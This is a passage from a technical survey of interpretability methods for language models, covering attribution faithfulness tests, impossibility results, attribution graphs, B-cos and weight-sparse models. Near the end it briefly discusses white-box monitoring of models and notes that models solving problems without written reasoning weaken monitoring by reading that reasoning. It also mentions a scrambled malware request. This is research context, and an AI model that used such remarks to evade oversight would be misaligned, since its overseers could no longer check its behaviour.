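*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore adds the "soft" versions of both tests that Zhao and Aletras introduced in 2023. The soft tests set a random part of each word's embedding to zero. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90 per cent of its numbers in the sufficiency test and about 10 per cent in the comprehensiveness test. Ordinary deletion treats all the top words alike, whatever their scores, which *Noiser* (2025) gives as another reason to prefer the soft tests. But a partly erased embedding is also unlike anything in the training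 data. The soft tests also require scores between 0 and 1, so a researcher has to convert signed merged scores, and the result may depend on the conversion.

Another solution is to delete the top words throughout the training data and train a new model on what is left. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) uses a version of this test, called Remove and Retrain. The altered inputs then resemble the data the model was trained on, but it is no longer the original model. With "movie" gone from the reviews, the new model might learn to use "dull", which the original ignored.

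Some researchers test stability instead. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored each word by deleting it, then made small changes to the text, such as typos, reordered words and paraphrases. The top-scoring word changed in 47 per cent of cases for two encoder models and 12.5 per cent for four decoder models. The encoders were also far smaller, so architecture may not explain the difference. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that scores are faithful. A method that always highlighted the first word would be very stable, and accurate scores should change if the model's behaviour changes.

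### A theorem about guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some widely used scores, even when correctly calculated, can be useless for predicting what a model does when one input feature changes a little. For example, they may not help a researcher tell whether the output would go up or down.

In their setup, a user knows that one of two behaviours is the true one and has to choose using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is

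$$\text{Specificity}\le 1-\text{Sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.
- The feature can vary over a continuous range around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the question is about.
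- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

The problem appears even with one feature. If its input is 1 and its baseline is 0, completeness requires its score to be $f(1)-f(0)$.

| Function | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
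| Rises steadily from 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Output rises |
| Climbs to 2 at $x=½$, then falls | 0 | 1 | +1 | Output falls |
| Falls from 5 to ½ at $x=½$, then rises | 5 | 1 | −4 | Output rises |

The first two functions have the same score but behave in opposite ways near the input. The first and third behave identically there but have scores of opposite sign. The score depends on what happens at the baseline, which may have little to do with the user's question.

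A worst-case theorem might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of any complete and linear score was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images.

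The theorem matters most for merged scores that meet the standards of the earlier sections. Splitting the logit into component terms and computing Shapley values for each gives word totals that are complete and linear. Keeping the component scores separate doesn't obviously help either, because the construction behind the theorem also covers functions with several outputs, and each component's term could be one of those outputs.

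However, the theorem needs a feature with a continuous range, or at least more than a few values, and a word that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem therefore applies to changes in a word's embedding vector, but not directly to deletion. Deletion can still surprise a reader of Shapley values. For example, "good" has a positive Shapley value in "not good", but deleting it raises the score.

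These scores can still be a correct division of the output relative to the baseline, despite the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover methods that break completeness, such as attention rollout or AttnLRP, but that is no reason to prefer them.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise researchers to define the task first and then query the model directly. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, and there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a response of the size they specify more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Questions about words can take far fewer runs. Measuring the effect of deleting each word of a twenty-word review takes 21, one for the full review and one for each deletion.

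### Words that act only together

Some questions need more than one number per word. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the example of a model that recognises a study from the objects in it:

$$f=3\,x_{\text{book}}+2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. The Shapley values are 3⅔ for the book and ⅔ each for the desk and the lamp. A model that added 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔ would have the same Shapley values. But removing the lamp lowers the first model's output by 2 points and the second's by only ⅔. If the desk is already gone, removing the lamp doesn't change the first model's output.

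Deng and colleagues write a model's output as a Taylor expansion around the baseline. Terms with one variable give its independent effect, and terms with several give their interaction. They show that fourteen attribution methods differ only in how they divide these effects among the variables. Shapley values split the 2-point lamp interaction three ways. Deleting one object at a time gives each of the three objects the full 2 points, so the scores sum to 9 for an output of 5.

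One proposal is that a faithful method should assign each variable's independent effect only to that variable, and divide each interaction in full among only the variables involved. Shapley values, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's rescale rule all meet these conditions. But the conditions don't determine how much of an interaction each variable should get. When the interaction was $a^2b$ instead of $ab$, Shapley values and integrated gradients gave "not" different scores from each other.

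Janizek and colleagues keep a separate score for each pair of words. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to its own output. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the score of word $i$, the method asks how much word $j$ contributes to that score:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=\phi_j\bigl(\phi_i(x)\bigr)$$

For two different words, this works out as

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x_i')(x_j-x_j')\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2F\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

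The scores for all pairs, including each word paired with itself, sum to $F(x)-F(x')$.

Applying both methods to the formula for "not good", $-0.2a+0.8b-1.2ab$, gives different amounts of interaction.

| Method | "not" by itself | "good" by itself | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −0.8 | +0.2 | No separate score |
| Integrated Hessians | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| Taylor interactions | −0.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

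The Taylor version recovers the terms of the formula. Integrated Hessians puts only half of the interaction in the pair's score (−0.3 in each order) and adds the rest to the scores of the separate words. Its score for "not" is therefore −0.5, although the effect of "not" alone is −0.2.

Pair scores can still show how a model processes a sentence. Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". A small variant of BERT classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and a simpler network classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent. In the first model, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The second model had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "not".

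Interactions can also be split among components. In the earlier division of "not good" into attention and feed-forward terms, the interaction is −0.1 for attention and −1.1 for the feed-forward blocks. This split attributes nearly all of the negation to the feed-forward blocks' output, which the word scores don't show.

The drawback of scoring pairs is the number of scores. A twenty-word review has 190 pairs of words, which gives 4,560 scores if we split each pair's score among BERT's 24 blocks. Computing them is also slow. With 500 input features and 1,000 examples, Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampling version of Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians scaled better because gradient software can compute many pairs in parallel.

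### Replacing a component's output

Deleting words tests only the word totals. To test a component's score, a researcher can run the model on two texts and replace the component's output on the first with its output on the second. Suppose the model gives "not good" a score of −0.6 and "very good" a score of +1.0. The researcher runs "not good" again with one feed-forward block's output taken from "very good", and the model's score rises to −0.1. Changing that block's output alone has produced 0.5 of the 1.6 difference between the texts.

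This test has an advantage over deletion because the model produces the inserted vector for real text, although the vector's combination with the others may still be unusual. The second text also determines what the test measures. "Very good" isolates the effect of the negation, while "not bad" would isolate the effect of the adjective. Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant in this test.

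Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that replacing components one at a time needs a separate run for each component, and that a full account would need a run for every combination of them.

### Matryoshka attribution

Their method, from September 2026, learns a ranking of components by training on the replacement test itself. At each step, it picks a random number $k$ of components to keep and turns the current scores $s_H$ into weights:

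$$\alpha_H=\sigma(s_H+c_k),\qquad \sum_H\alpha_H=k$$

Here $\sigma$ is a curve from 0 to 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights sum to $k$. Each component's output becomes a mixture of its normal output, with weight $\alpha_H$, and its output for the other text, with weight $1-\alpha_H$. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ varies, one ranking has to work for both small and large sets, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones.

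The evaluation replaces every component outside the top $k$ completely. Let $D(k)$ be the lead, in logits, of the original answer over the answer to the other text. Then

$$\text{Faith}(k)=\frac{D(k)-D(0)}{D(\text{all})-D(0)}$$

Suppose the lead is −2 with every component replaced, +3 in a normal run, and +2 with only the top tenth of components kept. Keeping that tenth recovers 4 of the 5 points between −2 and +3, so the faithfulness is 0.8. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of such methods, uses the area under this curve as its score. The area can exceed 1 because leaving out components that oppose the answer can push the lead above its normal value.

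The version of Matryoshka attribution that ranks connections between components scored 5.6 on the public leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The version that ranks whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks also did well on twelve combinations of task and model, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Method | Average score, validation texts | Matryoshka's average lead, test texts |
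|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | – |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.46 | 1.60 |
| Random ranking | about 0.25 | 1.79 |

It beat each of these methods on all twelve combinations. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of a simple version of the training gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Without learning, the method scored 1.33, so most of its advantage comes from the later training.

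However, the size of the lead depends on the measure. Matryoshka attribution trains on the same logit difference that the benchmark scores, and the area depends mostly on large sets of components. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure called compactness, which gives more weight to small sets and counts only how often the model still prefers the original answer. On the validation texts, integrated gradients was nearly as good as Matryoshka attribution by this measure, scoring 0.47 against 0.48, while AttnLRP scored 0.43.

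The scores also don't sum to a logit. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because $c_k$ falls by 10. This makes the method neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. Arora and colleagues think it matters more that they followed Bilodeau and colleagues' advice and optimised directly for a chosen task. But the result is one ranking of components for a whole task, which doesn't show how each word in a particular review affected the decision.

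### A test for merged scores

A merged picture is more complicated than an ordinary heat map, so it should have to earn the extra detail. On texts that the researcher didn't use to choose the method's settings, it should do four things:

1. **Beat whole-model scores.** Its word totals should predict the effects of deleting or replacing words better than scores that ignore the components.
2. **Beat the best single component.** If the scores from layer 8 do as well alone, merging them with others adds nothing.
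3. **Beat a random merge.** The same component scores, combined with random weights, should do worse. Otherwise the composition rule isn't contributing anything.
4. **Predict interventions on named components.** If the picture gives "not" a large score in a certain block, then replacing that block's output with its output for a text without "not" should have a large effect.

The fourth requirement is the hardest, and the only one specific to the component scores. In the Shapley division of "not good", "not" scored −0.15 in attention and −0.65 in the feed-forward blocks. If a researcher hides "not" but changes only what one kind of block writes to the final vector, the model's score rises by 0.2 for attention and by 1.2 for the feed-forward blocks. The Shapley scores rank the two effects correctly but underestimate their sizes, because Shapley values average over cases with and without "good".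 A researcher should therefore say in advance whether the scores are meant to predict sizes or only a ranking.

Published methods have met parts of this test. In deletion tests, DecompX and UNPACK each beat some rival word scores. UNPACK's link scores predicted the effect of cutting those links, and conductance predicted the effect of removing filters from an image classifier. Mersha and Kalita compared their merged scores with those from the last layer alone, but for text they measured only agreement with people's highlights, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. Matryoshka attribution meets the fourth requirement, but only for components.

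Merging is supposed to add a number for the effect of a particular word through a particular component, but none of these results tests that number. Thogesan and colleagues' merged scores haven't met any of the four requirements.

### What readers infer from heat maps

Even a faithful saliency map can mislead people. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with the words shaded by supposed importance. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so the colour was the only real information about importance.

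The 7,500 ratings also depended on things that should have been irrelevant, including the word's length, sentiment and position. People rated short words as less important and emotionally intense words as more important, so they may underrate "not", which is short and has little sentiment of its own. Word length still had an effect when the researchers used real integrated gradients scores. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed this effect, probably because a long word no longer had a larger coloured area. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these biases with SHAP values on Wikipedia sentences, and found that a word's neighbours also affect its rating.

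In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people rate two kinds of explanation for a fake-review detector. One was a heat map that highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation, and the other was a text that a language model wrote around the cues people use to judge reviews. People rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust and decision support. But the study measured how people perceived the explanations, and a text built from people's own reasoning could easily get higher ratings while describing the detector less accurately.

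In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) tested an application that shows word attributions and analyses of a model's internal features, along with written explanations from a second model. Among 18 computer science students, the attribution heat map got the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5. Students at every level of experience still answered at least 95 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly on average. An automatic check confirmed 56 of 61 claims that the second model made about integrated gradients heat maps. Eidt and Feldhus call this faithfulness, but the check only compares the claims with the heat map, which could itself be wrong about the model.

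More detail can also make people too trusting. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of a model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Colouring words by attribution scores from several components could have a similar effect, but attribution is a different quantity from uncertainty, so that would need its own experiment.

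It is more useful to test whether a map helps readers predict the model's output, which researchers call simulatability, than to ask whether they like it. Studies with people are slow, so some researchers use language models as the readers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used such a reader and found that attributions to whole sentences helped more than other attribution-based explanations, and that rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose gave only very small gains. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that a language model can predict the answer without using the explanation. A high score may reflect the reader's own ability at the task, so these experiments can't yet replace studies with people.

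## What would make the account a white box

Suppose a merged account passed every test, and its score for each word in each component correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. Whether that would make the model a white box, as Thogesan and colleagues propose, depends on what "white box" means.

In its weakest sense, a white box is a model whose insides a researcher can inspect. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) uses the term this way to distinguish white-box monitoring, which uses a model's internal activations, from black-box monitoring, which uses only its outputs and written reasoning. BERT's weights are public, so in this sense it was a white box before anyone computed a word score.

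Zachary Lipton set out two stricter requirements in his 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. This is stricter than the simulatability of an explanation, which only requires that readers can predict the output. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state. A short decision tree for loans meets both requirements. BERT is far from simulatable. Its encoder has about 85 million weights, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need almost eleven years to process the four tokens of "not good". Its weights also come without stated meanings.

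A chart of word scores for each component is short enough to read, but it gives the components numbers rather than meanings.

### What a perfect table leaves out

Two hypothetical sentiment models differ in a single feed-forward block. The rest of each model adds −0.2 for "not", +0.8 for "good" and +0.2 for "very". In the negation model, the block adds −1.2 when "not" comes before a word of praise. In the counting model, it adds −1.2 whenever the review has more than one word.

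| Visible words | Block in the negation model | Block in the counting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0 | 0 |
| "not good" | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| "very good" | 0 | −1.2 |

For "not good", the two blocks write the same value in every masked version. Each word therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.6 in the block, and the words' totals are −0.8 and +0.2 in both models. A separate score for the pair would not distinguish the models either, because it would be −1.2 in both. These numbers are all exact, but the counting model gives "very good" a score of −0.2 and labels it negative, while the negation model gives it +1.0.

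Scoring more reviews can expose the difference, and "very good" is enough to do so. But the tables would still lack the rule, which the explanation needs, so the researcher would have to guess it from examples. The tables also can't cover every two-token review, because BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 900 million of them.

Word scores also leave out intermediate results. When a model completes "36+59=" with "95", even a perfect table of each number's effect in every layer would not show whether a layer had worked out the last digit, estimated the sum or looked up the answer.

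### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic's interpretability team, is the strongest attempt so far to combine labelled parts into an account of one decision. It starts from the problem that single neurons are hard to label. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that any one neuron helps represent many concepts.

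The team therefore trained a substitute for the feed-forward blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, number in the millions, but only a few hundred or fewer are active on a typical token. With $x^l$ for the residual stream at layer $l$, the features' activations $a^l$ and the estimate $\hat y^l$ of the feed-forward block's output are

$$a^{l}=\text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}\bigr),\qquad \hat y^{l}=\sum_{k=1}^{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}\,a^{k}$$

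JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real blocks' outputs and penalises it for using many features at once. People then label the features, mostly by looking at the texts that activate them.

An attribution graph describes how these features interact on one prompt. It has four kinds of node: the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the logits of likely next tokens, and error nodes. An error node contains the part of a feed-forward block's output that the features failed to reproduce. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

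$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them, through the residual stream and attention. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a later feature, it contributes 0.6 to that feature's input. A feature's incoming edges add up to its whole input, before the threshold.

The edges add up because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values on the prompt. DecompX and UNPACK freeze the same quantities but use the model's own components instead of learned features. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's outputs exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

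For "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has several parallel paths. On one, features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature that detects this pair, which then promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, with one feature standing for "about 92", and together the paths give 95. When the researchers reversed the feature for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But reversing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

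This account is much closer to what people hope for from a white box than a table of word scores. It identifies intermediate results and describes how they combine, and some of its predictions about interventions were correct.

### How much the graphs explain

A direct check is to run the model with the transcoder in place of its feed-forward blocks and no error terms. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of cases. They used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so that easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

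Two less strict measures apply to individual graphs. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from words and features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that leads all the way back to words. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, completeness is 0.80, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the influence leads back to a word after two steps, and 0.51 after three. In one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, which tends to make paths longer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

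Those scores are for full graphs, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning makes the graphs readable but lowers their completeness. For one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55 nodes, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

Intervention experiments give mixed support for the graph. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers changed the model's internal vectors, the graph's underlying model predicted the direction of the change one layer later fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but its errors grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. The experiments kept attention weights fixed, so they could not detect mistakes about attention.

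Attention is the largest gap. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless", and they chose case studies in which attention was not central.

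Other failures come from the features. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the model's refusal to its source. Features can also be too specific. No single feature was active in all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". And a graph shows only active features by default, although a decision may depend on a feature that something else has suppressed.

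"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even in those cases, each graph explains only part of the computation on one prompt. These results are a real achievement for a production language model, but they fall well short of making the model a white box.

### The state of the work in late 2026

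Outside researchers can draw these graphs for models with public weights, using a library that Anthropic described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Several groups have also worked on the gap in attention. Attention matches queries with keys, so it is natural to attribute it to pairs of features, one from the query and one from the key. In the Aunt Sally example, the pair would be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt".

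Kamath and colleagues added attributions of this kind to the graphs in 2025. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that this helped to explain attention patterns but usually didn't produce simple attention circuits, because the behaviour was spread across many heads. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) went further with GPT-2 and replaced the queries and keys, the values and the feed-forward blocks with three kinds of transcoder. About 10 to 20 query features and as many key features are active per token. With 15 of each, one attention score between two tokens has 225 feature pairs to explain.

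Better features may not be enough to make a model readable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that even perfect features would have to share the limited dimensions of the residual stream. Two features that are never active together could then have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. Someone reading the weights as if they were a computer program would mistake that weight for part of the algorithm.

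In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the need for learned features. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises related work, also from Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. According to the post, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether this holds for their unpublished architectures. If Cammarata is right, decomposability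 would be easier to achieve, because researchers could label the model's own parts instead of a substitute's, but they would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

Two of the teams best placed to attempt a full decomposition have moved away from it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to decompose models fully into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing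 out their reasoning, so reading what they write is a less reliable way to monitor them.

Lindsey presents this as a response to urgent needs and does not argue that full decomposition is impossible. But the methods the team now wants are white-box in the weak sense that they inspect activations. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens for reading the concepts a model represents at each layer. Like the logit lens, it doesn't show how the model's components produced the reading.

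### Several accounts of the same behaviour

Even if a graph is complete, another graph might explain the same decision differently. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' graph with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. It also hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. The shorter account is easier to read, but it is wrong about the mechanism if the original model contains that chain.

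Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how many accounts can fit one network. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one recipe for it:

$$(a\ \text{or}\ b)\ \text{and not}\ (a\ \text{and}\ b)$$

$$(a\ \text{and not}\ b)\ \text{or}\ (b\ \text{and not}\ a)$$

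The formulas always give the same answer, but they have different intermediate steps. The network is so small that the researchers were able to search it almost exhaustively in two ways.

One search began with the network, testing every possible subnetwork with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then looked for ways to read each neuron in a subnetwork as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with its activations. It found an average of 535.8 readings per subnetwork, or about 45,500 in all.

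The other search began with two candidate recipes. For each intermediate step, the researchers looked for neurons that could represent it. They then replaced those neurons' values with values from another input and checked whether the output changed as the recipe predicted. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each recipe.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with recipes. In the first search, no network had exactly one account. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

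Word scores avoid this problem by asking for less. Both formulas above have the same Shapley values, which ignore the steps in between.

One reply is that a unique account may be unnecessary. Physicists use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues take seriously the pragmatic view that an account could be good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Their 159 placements fit this view fairly well, since each correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the chosen values. The 85 subnetworks fit it less well because the researchers tested them in isolation, so an account based on one might fail in the full network.

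Another option is to choose the simplest account, but in these experiments that didn't narrow the choice to one. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They prefer stricter tests, in which researchers have to justify leaving any part of the network out of an account, and they suggest requiring several kinds of evidence at once.

Another fair objection is that a network with six hidden neurons is nothing like a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Their counts give some reason to doubt that it will, since the counts rose with network size and fell only partly with more tasks. For a merged account of BERT, then, reproducing the model's outputs is weak evidence for a particular explanation of its components. The explanation should also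 correctly predict the effects of interventions that a rival explanation gets wrong.

### B-cos language models

Instead of explaining an ordinary model after training, researchers can build one whose parts compose more easily. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, do this by removing all the biases from BERT-style models and changing how each layer uses its weights. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. A B-cos unit computes

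$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{T}x\cdot|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. With $B=1$ this is an ordinary product. With $B=1.5$, the value Wang and colleagues use, the unit responds less to inputs that point away from its weights. For $\hat w=(1,0)$ and $x=(3,4)$, the product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output falls to about 2.3. An input of the same length that points exactly along the weights, (5, 0), keeps its full 5. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with patterns that matter for the task.

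For a given text, every step is now a matrix applied to its input, and the whole model reduces to one linear map:

$$f(X)=W_L(A_L)\cdots W_2(A_2)\,W_1(X)\,X=W(X)\,X$$

Here $X$ holds the token embeddings and $A_l$ is the input to layer $l$. A token's score is its embedding multiplied by its part of $W(X)$, and the scores sum exactly to the logit. There are no biases, which DecompX has to divide among the words by convention.

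Wang and colleagues compared the comprehensiveness of several explanations. The table lists the scores in percentage points (higher is better) for news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Model and explanation | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, DecompX | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary BERT, sampled Shapley values | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
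| B-cos BERT, gradient × input | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT, LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| B-cos BERT, its own linear map | **64.2** | **75.3** | **59.7** |

The linear map beats the best method on ordinary BERT by an average of 14.6 points. Part of this lead comes from the change of model, since a model that relies on fewer words is more sensitive to losing them. The linear map beats the best other method on the same B-cos model by an average of 8.7 points. Its explanations are also faster to compute, taking 0.08 seconds for 100 film reviews, compared with 0.76 seconds for DecompX on ordinary BERT.

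Conversion lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 94.1 to 89.9 per cent, so the model made about 70 per cent more mistakes. Extra pre-training after the conversion raised accuracy on the reviews to 91.8 per cent. The converted models could also rely more on misleading words. Ordinary BERT labelled 52.9 per cent of the HateXplain texts containing "black" as hateful or offensive, compared with 56.9 per cent for the B-cos model with $B=1.5$ and 73.5 per cent with $B=2.5$. Wang and colleagues tested only encoder models for classification.

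B-cos models come close to satisfying the premise about chaining, because the product of the layers' matrices, $W(X)$, is the model's actual calculation for a given text. But $W(X)$ depends on the text, so replacing "not" with "very" changes the matrix as well as the input, and the new matrix can't be worked out from the old one. In the earlier thought experiment, the same linear map for "not good" could describe both the negation model and the counting model. A B-cos model's word scores are therefore exact, but this doesn't make the model's parts decomposable in Lipton's sense.

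### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the parts themselves understandable. They trained small decoder-only models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

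To see whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction quality. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

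The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first feed-forward block computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Each part has a meaning and a person can follow the calculation by hand, so for this one task the account meets both of Lipton's requirements.

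Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If each mark is 1, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A table of word scores for short lists would not have revealed this weakness, because the weakness depends on the rule for combining the tokens.

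Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed roughly a day to explain each of three circuits by hand, even though the tasks were simple and the circuits looked easy.

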